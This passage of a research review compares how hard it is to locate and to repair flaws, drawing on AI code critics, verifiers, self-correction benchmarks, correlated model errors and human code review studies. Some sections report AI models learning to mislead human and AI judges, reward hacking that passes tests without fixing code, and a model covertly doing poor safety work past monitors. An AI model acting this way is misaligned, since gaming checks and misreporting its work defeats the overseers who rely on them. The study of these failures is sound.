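| Logical deduction | 37% | 22% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 18% | 11% |
| Matching brackets | 18% | 5% |

Knowing the location clearly helped, but the paper's title makes correction sound easier than it was. Across all 1,524 wrong answers, PaLM 2 corrected about 26% when given the true location and 12% when given a random one, though it received no explanation of the mistake and made only one new attempt at each solution. A wrong location could also do harm, because restarting sometimes spoiled a right answer. Tyen and colleagues simulated less accurate locators. On most puzzles, the locator had to be right about 60% to 70% of the time before the share of wrong answers corrected exceeded the share of right answers spoiled, and GPT-4 was less accurate than that.

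*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) found a similar limit in code. A model wrote a program, and if the program failed its tests, the model received the error message, explained what had gone wrong and tried to fix the program. When a stronger model wrote the explanation instead, more repairs succeeded in every combination tested.

They then took 40 programs by GPT-4 that had failed their tests and recruited 16 programmers to explain the failures. GPT-4 attempted 25 repairs for each explanation, using either its own or a person's:

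| Difficulty of the problem | Repairs that passed with GPT-4's explanations | Repairs that passed with people's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 43% | 62% |
| Interview | 19% | 46% |
| Competition | 4% | 15% |
| All | 33% | 53% |

GPT-4's explanations were obviously wrong in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for people's. People sometimes said they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did.

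The tests had already detected the flaw in each program, and the error message often included an input that triggered it. GPT-4 still struggled to explain what was wrong, so having such an input doesn't always make a flaw easy to locate. However, the programmers' explanations often suggested a change, such as using a different algorithm, so they may have supplied part of the repair. On the competition problems, 85% of repairs failed even with a person's explanation.

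*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) has the same difficulty. It tested how well models could improve their answers to 1,000 problems in fields including law and mathematics. Without help, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained less than 2 percentage points over five rounds. When told which checklist items their answers had failed to satisfy, most large models scored above 90% by the fifth round. The paper concludes that identifying what to fix was the main obstacle. But most of the checklists were derived from reference answers, so an unmet item could reveal part of the correct answer as well as the location of a flaw.

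### What newer models can find

Models can now locate nearly every simple fault in a short program. Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, planted 610 single-line faults in solutions to programming exercises. Three current models located between 98.2% and 99.9% of them by reading the code alone. The researchers also rewrote the programs without changing their behavior, for example by renaming variables and restructuring loops. After similar rewriting, earlier models had missed 78% of the faults they had previously located. The newer models still located at least 96.7%.

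These were easy conditions for a critic. The programs were typically 8 to 19 lines long and came with a precise description of what they should do. The researchers also told the models that there was exactly one bug, so the models didn't have to determine whether the code was faulty or risk a false alarm on correct code.

Models are much worse at finding flaws in long records of work. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, asked six models to find the first mistake in records of AI agents at work, some of them 200 steps long. The best model for each type of task found the exact step in 26.8% of failed software tasks and 32.3% of failed computer terminal tasks. Counting answers within three steps of the mistake raised the best results to 49% and 54%. Stronger models have come out since, and people don't always agree on which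 step was the first mistake. A much smaller model that the team trained on labelled records did better than the six, so at least some of the weakness comes from a lack of suitable training.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that detecting a failed run is much easier than locating its first mistake, but their figures support this less clearly than they suggest. They score detection with F1, which combines precision and recall, and the best scores were 70% on software tasks and 88% on terminal tasks. Because 51% of the software runs and 75% of the terminal runs had failed, a model that called every run a failure would have scored 68% and 86%. GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failed software runs but also flagged about 55% of the successful ones, so it had some ability to detect failure, but far too little to be a dependable reviewer.

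Which half is harder also depends on how much help an agent gets from its environment. The agents doing software tasks overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still completed 72% of the tasks, because failing tests and error messages exposed problems they had missed. The agents working in a terminal usually noticed their mistakes but completed only 19% of the tasks. The researchers consider this comparison preliminary because the samples were small, but it suggests that finding the flaw is harder where good tests can guide a repair, and that fixing it can be harder where such tests are missing.

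*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) reports an experiment close to a modern version of the 2023 one. Agents that operate computer applications took over tasks in which an error had already occurred. They recovered in 102 cases without help, in 145 when the researchers told them that there was an error, and in 226 when they also learned its location. The location helped nearly twice as much as the warning. Even with the location, every model failed in at least 58% of cases. Security benchmarks that score detection and patching separately allow a similar comparison for code.

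### Judging a whole solution

*The Verification Horizon* argues more broadly that checking has become harder than producing. The Qwen Team, which develops AI models at Alibaba, says that a good verifier for training coding agents must be scalable, faithful and robust. It must use few enough resources to run at the scale of training, give verdicts that reflect what the user wanted, and stay accurate on unfamiliar work and when a model is learning to exploit it.

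The team argues that most existing methods meet only two of these. Tests cover only a small part of what users want, AI judges are not robust, and expert reviewers are too scarce. The team tried four kinds of verifier for different kinds of work:

| Verifier | Work it judged | One result |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, with a monitor for cheating | Fixes to existing programs | Successes without detected cheating rose from 40% to 61%. |
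| An AI that operates the finished page | Websites | Training on the work it preferred raised a score from human evaluators from 78 to 84. |
| Users' reactions during a conversation | Everyday programming requests | Success on an internal benchmark was 28%, against 15% after ordinary training on the same data. |
| An AI that inspects and runs the code | Whole programs written from a description | The best model picked the best of up to four programs in 70% of tasks. |

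The experiment with the monitor shows why tests alone were not enough. The monitor searched the record of each attempt for shortcuts, such as looking up the original fix online, and training penalised the attempts that used them. Another AI regularly inspected new attempts for unfamiliar shortcuts, and the team added the recurring ones to the monitor's list. Across three benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed the tests while using a detected shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%. However, the team measured this drop with the monitor itself, which would have missed any shortcut not on its list, so the remaining rate of cheating could be higher than 0.56%.

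These experiments are stronger evidence that it is hard to certify a whole solution than that it is hard to find a single flaw. The AI that inspected whole programs had to weigh many requirements and give an overall score, which the team compared with the results of tests the AI had not seen. None of the experiments measured both how often a verifier found a particular flaw and how often it could fix one. The monitor could search every attempt for a shortcut once somebody had described it, which suggests that a familiar kind of flaw can be easy to find. Discovering shortcuts that nobody had described yet was harder.

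The team also found that the inspecting AI sometimes fixed bugs in a program before scoring it, so its report left them out. In those cases it failed as a critic even though it had found and repaired the flaw. Clearer instructions raised its rate of picking the best program from 58% to 67% over four versions, but the rate then fell to 60% when the team added more detailed rules.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about models that decide whether to accept code. Lenient reviewers accepted most of the wrong code, and strict ones rejected about half of the correct code. Tests that the coding agents wrote barely reduced the chance of a failure. An overseer who relied on one of these strict reviewers to reject whatever looked doubtful and ask again would therefore send back about half of the correct work.

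## The case that oversight needs more than a list of flaws

Some researchers think that arguments about whether finding or fixing flaws is harder leave out much of the problem. A critic could be very good at locating flaws and still leave its overseer unable to decide whether to accept the work. The overseer needs reports worth the time it takes to check them. It also needs to learn something when the critic reports nothing, since overseers accept most changes only once the critic has stopped objecting. And the critic has to miss different flaws than the author does, or it will overlook the ones the author left in.

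### Reports worth checking

OpenAI's December 2025 account of its code critic deals mainly with the cost of reading reports. Trębacz and colleagues value a comment at pS − V − (1 − p)F, where p is its chance of being right, S the saving from a real catch, V the cost of checking and F the harm of a false alarm. A comment is therefore worth making when

$$p > \frac{V+F}{S+F}$$

Here are two invented cases, with costs in minutes:

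| Possible flaw | S | V | F | Lowest p worth reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of customer data | 600 | 60 | 30 | 14% |
| Confusing error message | 30 | 10 | 5 | 43% |

If each comment has a 30% chance of being right, the one about customer data saves a net 99 minutes on average, while the one about the error message takes 4.5 minutes more than it saves. Whether a comment is worth making also depends heavily on how long it takes to check. If the comment about the error message took 30 minutes to check, it would not be worth making even if it were certainly right. If it came with a failing test that took 2 minutes to run, it would be worth making as long as its chance of being right was above 20%.

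Checking a critic's comment can easily take an hour. Trębacz recalls several that seemed wrong at first and took that long to confirm. A busier programmer might have dismissed them, leaving real flaws in the code even though the critic had found them. Even the experienced engineers OpenAI hired to evaluate comments found it hard to judge them on code they didn't maintain.

The formula also explains why OpenAI wants precision from the deployed critic and recall from the checks it uses in training. No programmer reads the comments during training, so V and F are close to zero and even an unlikely flaw is worth reporting. Those checks can also use extra task information, whereas a deployed critic often has to infer what the programmer intended. OpenAI trains the deployed critic separately because a coding model trained to pass an oversensitive check might write overly cautious code.

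Dedicated training improved OpenAI's critic, and so did access to the whole codebase, since a change can affect code elsewhere. Suppose a change makes a function return an empty list instead of nothing. Whether this is a bug depends on the functions that call it, which may be in other files. A critic that can read those files doesn't have to guess, and if it can also run the program, it can give the programmer an input that causes a failure.

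OpenAI's critic comments on 36% of the code changes written entirely by the company's coding agent, Codex. Those comments lead to a code change 46% of the time, compared with 53% for comments on people's changes. These shares are only a rough guide to precision, because programmers may postpone fixing a real flaw or follow a mistaken suggestion. Trębacz and colleagues conclude from the similar shares that the critic is about as effective on AI-written code as on people's code. But the shares cover only the comments the critic made, so they could stay the same even if it missed far more flaws in AI-written code.

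Another OpenAI experiment came closer to measuring missed flaws. The team took flaws that an earlier critic had reported and people had confirmed, and counted how many a newer critic found with different amounts of computation. The newer critic found a large share of the serious flaws even with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. More computation mostly reduced false alarms and made the critic's confidence a better guide to whether it was right.

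However, the critic consistently found fewer of the known flaws in Codex's code than in people's code, and its recall on Codex's code fell faster as computation decreased. This is a concern for scalable oversight because people will increasingly need help checking AI-written code. The experiment could also overstate recall on both kinds of code, since it left out every flaw the earlier critic had missed.

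### What a clean review is worth

A critic that reports nothing may have found nothing because the work is sound, or because it missed the flaw. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much the overseer should conclude. Let w be the share of changes that are flawed, m the chance that the critic passes a flawed change, and a the chance that it rejects a sound one. After a clean review, the odds that the change is flawed are

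$$\frac{w}{1-w}\times\frac{m}{1-a}$$

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, provide figures for a current model. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 to review AI-written patches to Django, a framework for building websites. All the patches had passed a benchmark's tests, but about one such patch in six fails a stricter set. The odds that a patch is wrong are therefore about 1 to 5, or 0.2, before the review. At its medium effort setting, the critic passed 47% of the wrong patches and rejected 6% of the correct ones. After a clean review, the odds are

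$$0.2\times\frac{0.47}{0.94}=0.1$$

The review has raised the share of correct patches from 83.3% to 90.9%, but one accepted patch in 11 (9.1%) is still wrong. To bring this down to one in 100, the critic would have to pass no more than about 5% of the wrong patches.

The critic may be better than these figures suggest. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches in the experiment, the stricter test may check something the original request didn't require, so accepting some of those patches could have been right.

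It is natural to feel reassured when a critic finds several flaws and the author fixes them all. But finding many flaws can be a sign that more remain. Suppose careful authors leave an average of 0.5 flaws in a change and hasty authors leave an average of 4. Each group writes half of the changes, and a critic has a 60% chance of catching any given flaw. If flaws occur at random around those averages, following a Poisson distribution, Bayes' theorem gives these results:

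| Flaws the critic finds | Chance that the author was hasty | Average number of flaws still in the change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 0.35 |
| 3 | 98% | 1.6 |

The second row assumes that the author has already fixed all three reported flaws. The change still contains, on average, more than four times as many flaws as a change in which the critic found nothing.

A clean review can also mean that the critic barely examined the patch. At its low effort setting, Opus 5.5 skipped its reasoning in 18 of 90 reviews and passed the patch every time, though six of those 18 patches were wrong. It skipped its reasoning more often on correct patches, so it may have been picking out easy cases, but someone who sees only the verdict can't tell whether the model reasoned first.

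Missed flaws do more harm when later work depends on them. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests, each starting from the code the previous one had left. A request was about twice as likely to fail if that code already contained an unnoticed mistake. On average, the agents completed 51% of the chains. They completed 59% when they were notified after each failed request that verification had failed and given one chance to repair the code. The message didn't include the location of the mistake. It helped because it was based on hidden tests, which gave the agents a reliable verdict they could not have produced themselves.

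### Mistakes that models overlook in their own work

If a clean review halves the odds of a flaw, a second clean review halves them again only when the second critic is as likely to catch the flaws the first one missed as the first was to catch flaws overall. A critic can also miss the same flaws as the work's author, especially when both are the same model.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models correct a mistake less often when it appears to be their own. Tsui put the same mistake either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer. In one example, the question was what 1 + 1 makes and the mistaken answer was 3. The model corrected this when the user appeared to have written it, but let it stand when it appeared in its own answer. Tsui measures the blind spot as

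$$1-\frac{\text{accuracy when the mistake seems to be the model's own}}{\text{accuracy when it seems to be the user's}}$$

A model that reached the right answer 80% of the time in the user's case and 20% of the time in its own case would have a blind spot of 75%. The average blind spot across 14 openly available models was 64.5%.

These models often had the knowledge to correct the mistake but didn't use it. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui attributes the problem to training examples that rarely show a writer noticing and correcting an error. The models in the main test did not reason at length before answering, but models trained to do so had little or no blind spot.

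Tsui planted the mistakes in the main test, so the 64.5% doesn't measure how often models overlook their own errors in ordinary use. Changing the apparent author helped much less with real mistakes than with planted ones. When Tsui took mistakes that models had really made and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Many of the rest may have been beyond the models' knowledge.

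Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, found a possible reason why a model can miss an error in a calculation it can do itself. Language models process text through a series of layers, and the four small models they studied checked simple sums in the middle layers but did most of the calculation in later ones. Feeding information from the later layers back into earlier ones made the models much better at detecting errors.

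The effect also appears in code review. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate patches the models had written. When the patch appeared in a new conversation, the models rated a working patch above a failing one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when they rated the patch later in the conversation where they had written it, and to 89% when they rated it in the same response. The drop came mainly from higher ratings for failing patches. Simply telling a model that it had written the patch had little effect, and giving it more time to reason didn't consistently help.

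A new conversation is therefore an easy improvement, and a model can be a useful critic of its own code. *Broken by Default* (2026) asked models to look for security problems in 89 pieces of their own code that a mathematical solver had proved vulnerable. The models recognised 70 as vulnerable. But because every piece was vulnerable, a model that called all code vulnerable would have got a perfect score.

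A model that starts afresh still lacks the knowledge it lacked before. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that when author and critic come from the same model family and have only the code to work from, the chance that both miss a flaw approaches the chance that one alone would miss it. The paper recommends giving the critic a specification, an independent statement of what the code should do. Comparing the code with the specification may reveal a missing requirement even if the code is consistent with itself.

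### Whether a different model helps

Using a critic from another company seems an obvious way to avoid shared mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how much this can help. If two critics miss a flaw with probabilities m₁ and m₂, and their misses have correlation ρ, the chance that both miss it is

$$m_1m_2+\rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

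Suppose two critics each miss 30% of flaws. The share of flaws that both miss is 9% if their misses are independent and 30% if they always miss the same ones. With a correlation of 0.36, the share is 16.6%, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it only to 14.5%. If each critic missed only 20% of flaws, the share would fall to 9.8% even with the correlation still at 0.36.

Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared how 15 open models judged true and false statements. They read each model's judgments from its internal activity in two ways. With the first method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the second, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The statements were fixed and much simpler than a code change, so the exact figures may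 not carry over to code review.

An overseer can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, both must be wrong about one of the statements. Suppose two models accept the same false statement in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those they also accept the true one. The overseer can be certain of those 6 errors because the models contradict themselves. In the other 4, they accept only the false statement, so the overseer can't distinguish their shared error from agreement on the truth. This method works worst for models trained to be consistent, because they rarely contradict themselves even when they are wrong.

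More capable models don't necessarily make more independent errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested how well leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI could choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. By the paper's measure, the three judges gave about as much independent evidence as 1.4 judges. Adding five weaker open models to a group of six leading ones doubled the independent evidence, from about 1.9 judges' worth to 3.8, and raised the accuracy of majority votes from 90% to 91.5%. But the original three were still more accurate than this more diverse group, at 93.3%.

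The effect of sharing a developer is less clear. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among accurate models and among models from the same developer. But Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from one company.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested what happens when different models write and review code. They used 116 programming problems. The reviewing model read a draft without running it and then wrote the final program:

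| Author of the draft | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% correct | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% correct | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude was the better reviewer of GPT-5.5's drafts, but GPT-5.5's reviews made Claude's programs worse. Review by a different model can therefore do harm if the reviewer is weaker or replaces correct work. Claude's reviews raised the score of GPT-5.5's drafts from 71.6% to 89.7%, but part of that gain may have come from Claude solving the problems itself, since its unreviewed programs scored slightly above 89.7%.

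A critic can also lose independence when it sees the result of another check, because it may then repeat that check's mistakes. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) used separate AI verifiers to stop code that passed a test without solving the problem, and they blocked most of it. When the verifiers were shown that the code had passed the test, most of them accepted more of these false solutions.

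### Training against a fallible judge

Training a model against a judge can turn the judge's occasional mistakes into regular ones. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported an early experiment of this kind in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They found that people usually checked programs with a few simple tests, so they rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Student programmers then had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests.

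After the model was trained, the students' approval rate for its programs rose by 14 percentage points, although the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. The students' error rate rose from 31% to 46%. The model had learned to write programs that were harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that people usually look for. The experiment used a small model, ten student evaluators and a deliberately crude reward, so it is better evidence that this can happen than of how often it does.

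Stronger AI judges don't reliably prevent the problem. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained small models against AI judges on tasks with no simple test of correctness. When the judges didn't reason before scoring, the models' scores from the training judge rose while their scores from a stronger judge fell, which revealed the problem. With reasoning judges, both scores rose. The models had learned to mislead the judges, and their methods also worked on GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in the training. An overseer who used GPT-4.1 as an independent check would have concluded that training had succeeded.

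Tests can reward the wrong behavior too. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 attempts at programming tasks that developers had used to train a coding agent. In 19.4% of them, the patch passed its tests but behaved differently from the correct fix in a situation that the original request described. An agent that learns from such examples learns to make mistakes that its tests don't catch.

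OpenAI has to watch for this in its own code review, because its coding agent and its critic use the same underlying model. Trębacz and colleagues say there is no clean way to measure whether the model is learning to avoid its own checks, so they look for signs that the critic is becoming less useful on AI-written changes. They had found none by December 2025. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its monitors had mostly failed to catch one of its models covertly doing poor work on safety research.

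One defence is to check the critic against results that don't depend on either model's judgement. *ExecuCritic* (2026) trains an author and a critic together but ties the critic's scores to what happens when the code runs, and reports that this helps prevent the author from exploiting the critic. How well this works depends on the quality of the tests the code has to pass.

### Why imperfect checks can still be worth having

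The main reply to these objections is that oversight doesn't have to depend on a single check. Trębacz and colleagues treat code review as one layer among several. Developers can also monitor a model's written reasoning, limit what it can do, and watch how the finished software behaves. These methods use different evidence, so one may reveal a flaw that another misses.

Even a critic that misses half the flaws can be worth having if it costs little. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, a review by Opus 5.5 at medium effort cost about 9 cents. If one accepted patch in six would otherwise be wrong, and the critic stops about half of those, stopping each wrong patch costs roughly a dollar, not counting the time people spend on the critic's reports. Trębacz and colleagues also say that fewer accepted changes at OpenAI now need later bug fixes, though other changes in how the company works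 could have contributed.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) provides some evidence that an additional critic can help despite shared errors. Song planted 150 errors in 30 AI-written pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that wrote them, each in a new conversation, found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of these reviews with one by another company's model raised this to 56.7%. But this was not significantly better than two reviews by the other company's model, so the gain may have come from using a better critic rather than combining different ones. The study was also small, and Song excluded some records because it was unclear whether they were unedited model output.

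Whether a layer helps also depends on how people respond to it. Suppose a person catches half of the flaws, and a critic independently catches half of the rest. Together they miss 25%. If the person becomes less careful and catches only 20%, they miss 40%, which is still better than the 50% the person would miss working alone. If the person relies entirely on the critic, they miss 50%, so the critic has made the review faster but no more accurate. If the person and the critic share blind spots, the result could be worse than without the critic.

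The case for layers is strongest when the checks take few resources and an occasional missed flaw is tolerable. It is weaker when one missed flaw could do great harm, or when the author is trying to get bad work accepted. Such an author can look for flaws that every layer misses, so the average miss rate is a poor measure of the danger.

### Work that has no tests

Much of the work that people hope to supervise with AI critics can't be tested by running it, as a program can. Joe Carlsmith discusses this problem in AI safety research in the fifth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* Some of this research resembles ordinary science, where experiments can show that an idea is wrong, and some can use formal methods such as mathematical proof. Carlsmith calls the rest conceptual research, and thinks it will be harder to evaluate because people mostly have to judge it by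 thinking about it.

Suppose an AI writes an argument that a certain training method will keep future models honest, and a critic objects that one of its assumptions is false. Nobody can check the objection by running the argument on a failing input. Experts may need days to judge it and may still disagree, as they already do about which alignment research is good. In OpenAI's formula, V is large, and p is unknown because there is no set of settled cases from which to learn how often the critic is right.

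When people can't fully verify a piece of work, they normally consider how it was produced. A researcher who can't check every step of a colleague's argument may still have good reason to believe that the colleague is trying to get it right. Carlsmith points out that this kind of evidence is harder to get for an AI, so overseers have to rely more on judging the work itself.

Some lessons from code should carry over to other fields. Reports that take too long to check will go unread, a clean review is worth little if the critic misses many flaws, and two critics with the same blind spot are not two independent checks. But the measured success of code critics doesn't carry over as easily, because their reports can come with failing tests and researchers can count the flaws the critics miss.

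Code is not always clear-cut either. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, a model examined the 55 incorrect patches and judged that the original request clearly required the tested behavior in only 6 cases. The rest depended at least partly on what the requester had wanted. Some conceptual errors, on the other hand, are easy to confirm, such as a circular definition or a claim with an obvious counterexample. A critic could help find these but be of little help in judging whether the argument addresses the right question.

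Carlsmith proposes automating the more testable research first and using it to improve methods for evaluating the rest. Researchers could, for example, test whether critics help people reach correct answers they can't check directly, using questions whose answers are known but hidden from both the people and the critics. Even if the critics passed this test, they might not be trustworthy on questions that nobody has answered, which may differ from the test questions in ways that matter.

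## What human code reviewers catch, miss and repair

Human reviewers miss many flaws too, which matters when judging an AI critic that misses half of them. Researchers have studied human reviewers by sorting their comments, tracing later bugs back to the changes they approved, and giving them code with known flaws. The results can look contradictory because these methods measure different things.

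### What reviewers comment on

Most problems that reviewers report don't affect what the program does. *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) studied nine reviews at a company that makes engineering software and 23 reviews by students. The company's reviewers found 388 defects and the students found 371. About 75% of the combined defects had no effect on the software's visible function.

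They define a functional defect as one that may cause the system to fail when the code runs. The rest, now usually called maintainability defects, make code harder to understand or change, or more prone to future errors. Suppose a function named `total` returns an average. If the rest of the program uses the result as an average, the misleading name is a maintainability defect. If one part uses it as a total, the program also has a functional defect.

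Mäntylä and Lassenius counted as a defect anything the review team agreed was a departure from quality, which included many small complaints about names and layout. The programmers had also tested their code before the review, which removed some functional bugs. Both practices raise the share of maintainability defects. Excluding false alarms, that share was 77% at the company and 85% among the students.

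Programmers can ignore review comments, so comments are an imperfect record of what a review achieves. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* (Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues, 2014) therefore classified more than 1,400 changes that programmers made between submitting their code and having it accepted. The changes came from two projects, a tool for monitoring software quality and a program that simulates molecules. Again, about 75% of the changes concerned maintainability and 25% concerned function. Programmers discarded between 7% and 35% of the comments, and 10% to 22% of the changes were not prompted by a written comment. These projects may be unusually careful, because they were the only two of more than 30 candidates that reviewed every change.

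Maintainability defects are worth fixing. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment that compared two versions of a system with the same functions but different structures. Adding features took 28% longer in the worse-structured version, and fixing errors took 36% longer. But these defects are a poor test of whether finding is easier than fixing. A reviewer who writes that `total` should be called `average` has already supplied the repair, and no test can show that the old name was wrong. A reviewer's precision also depends heavily on whether such comments count as real flaws.

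### Why a share of comments is not a detection rate

In *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, a short 2015 paper from Microsoft, Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford report that only about 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to a possible defect, and at least half were about maintainability. The paper accompanied a talk and doesn't explain how they classified the comments, but the figures are broadly in line with those in the other two studies.

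The paper's title doesn't follow from these figures, because reviewers could find most bugs and still write most of their comments about other things. The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* compares the mistake to dismissing smoking as a cause of lung cancer because only about 15% of smokers get the disease, when smoking causes more than 80% of cases.

Suppose a reviewer makes 20 comments and 3 of them identify real bugs. Then 15% of the comments are about bugs, however many bugs the code contains. But the reviewer's recall, the share of the code's bugs they found, is 100% if the code contained 3 bugs and 10% if it contained 30. If the reviewer stopped commenting on names and layout, the share of comments about bugs would rise, but recall would stay the same.

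Entropic Thoughts also suggests that if reviews averaged four comments each, more than half would include a comment about a defect. If each comment independently had a 15% chance of being about a defect, the figure would be 1 − 0.85<sup>4</sup>, or about 48%. That would still be a substantial share, but it wouldn't measure how many bugs the reviewers missed.

Mäntylä and Lassenius quote an older estimate by Barry Boehm and Victor Basili that reviews catch 60% of a product's defects, but warn that such counts can mislead because researchers define defects so differently.

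People also raise false alarms. Mäntylä and Lassenius describe an earlier study of 130 review sessions in which 22% of the reviewers' findings were not real defects and 18% were functional defects. Familiarity with the code seems to help. At Microsoft, programmers judged 33% of comments useful when the reviewer had never seen that part of the code, but about 67% by the reviewer's third review of it. The Microsoft figures don't measure precision, because a correct comment can be too trivial to be useful.

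### Tracing bugs back to the review that missed them

Researchers usually count the bugs that reviewers miss in real projects by working backwards from later fixes. The standard method, SZZ, takes the lines that a bug fix removed or replaced and searches the project's history for the last change to each one. If that change predates the bug report, SZZ identifies it as the source of the bug. Any reviewer who approved the change must then have missed the bug.

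For example, a programmer adds the condition `age > 18` to a website in March, and a reviewer approves it. In June, an 18-year-old complains of being refused, and another programmer replaces the condition with `age >= 18`. The version history shows that the March change was the last to touch that line before the fix, so the method counts the March review as having missed a bug.

This method can go wrong in several ways. If someone had only adjusted the line's spacing in April, the method would trace the bug to that change. If the original code had no age check and the fix added one, there would be no old line to trace. If the company had decided in June to start admitting 18-year-olds, the March reviewer would have missed nothing, but the method could still record a bug.

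Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues, in *Investigating Code Review Quality*, applied this method to a year of changes at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Of 28,127 reviews that approved a change, 54% approved one that was later identified as the source of a bug. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, they found that for 9% of the candidates the method had identified, later fixes had altered only formatting, comments or blank lines in the changed code. A larger problem is that Mozilla recorded bugs and feature requests in the same system. The researchers couldn't separate them, so they treated every later change as a bug fix. An ordinary improvement to a feature could therefore make the original review look like a failure.

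The 54% Mozilla figure leaves out the bugs that reviewers caught, so even if it is accurate, it is not the share of bugs they missed. Suppose two teams each review 100 changes and end up accepting 54 flawed ones, which gives both a figure of 54%. In the first team, 60 changes were flawed to begin with and reviewers corrected 6, so they missed 90% of the flawed changes. In the second team, all 100 were flawed and reviewers corrected 46, so they missed 54%.

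The study found that reviewers were more likely to approve a change later blamed for a bug when they had many other reviews waiting, had less experience or were reviewing a large change. These and the other factors in the researchers' models explained only 12% to 17% of the variation between good and bad reviews.

Comparing reviewed changes with unreviewed ones gives some idea of what review prevents. In *Four Eyes Are Better Than Two*, Bavota and Russo did this for part of the Android operating system, the office suite LibreOffice and the scientific program Scilab. In all three, the odds that a change would later need a bug fix were more than twice as high if nobody had reviewed it.

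The figures are clearest for LibreOffice, where the tracing method identified 5.6% of 45,763 unreviewed changes as introducing bugs, compared with 2.8% of 5,337 reviewed changes. If review caused the whole difference, it roughly halved the share of changes that introduced bugs. For Android and Scilab, the paper's counts don't match its percentages, but both show a lower rate for reviewed changes.

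Review may not explain all of the difference, because nobody assigned changes to review at random. Larger changes are more likely to be blamed for bugs, and in Android the unreviewed changes were larger. But in the other two projects, the reviewed changes were larger and still did better. Some supposedly unreviewed changes may have been reviewed by email, which would make the benefit of review look smaller than it was. Programmers may also write more carefully when they expect a colleague to read their code, so part of the benefit could come before the reviewer finds anything.

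The gap between 54% at Mozilla and 2.8% at LibreOffice is far too large to attribute to better reviewing. Bavota and Russo counted only later changes that fixed a confirmed bug, while Kononenko and colleagues also counted feature requests. The results also depend on how consistently programmers link their fixes to bug reports, because the method can't trace fixes it doesn't identify. These studies are therefore better for comparing reviews within a project than for estimating how many bugs reviewers miss in general.

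### Reviews of code with known bugs

An experiment can measure recall directly if the researchers know where the bugs are. For *Test-Driven Code Review* (2019), Spadini, Palomba and colleagues asked 92 developers to review changes to a small game and collected 154 reviews. One change contained four bugs and two maintainability problems, and the other five bugs and three maintainability problems. The researchers had planted most of the bugs, using common errors such as mishandled boundary cases.

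The experiment tested whether reviewers do better if they read a change's tests before its main code. A comment counted only if it was in the right place and correctly identified the problem, which is close to how this report uses the word "location".

| What reviewers saw | Bugs found in main code | Maintainability problems found in main code | Bugs found in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests first | 28% | 8% | 40% |
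| Main code first | 33% | 21% | 17% |
| Main code only | 28% | 18% | not shown |

Reviewers missed about two thirds of the bugs in the main code, whichever order they read the files in. The differences between the three figures for those bugs were not statistically significant. Reviewers had limited attention, so those who read the tests first found more bugs in the tests but noticed fewer maintainability problems in the main code.

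The developers achieved this recall of 28% to 33% under unfavourable conditions. They didn't know the project, had no colleagues to ask and spent only about five to seven minutes per review on average, although there was no time limit. People reviewing a program they maintain would probably do better. On the other hand, the researchers had told the developers to look for bugs, and the code contained more bugs than usual. Planted bugs may also be easier or harder to find than those programmers introduce by accident.

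### Security flaws that people overlook

Security flaws are a harder test because the program often works correctly for ordinary users. A website might display the right account when a customer types a name, but expose the whole database when an attacker types a database command. Failing to handle input safely in this way is called improper input validation.

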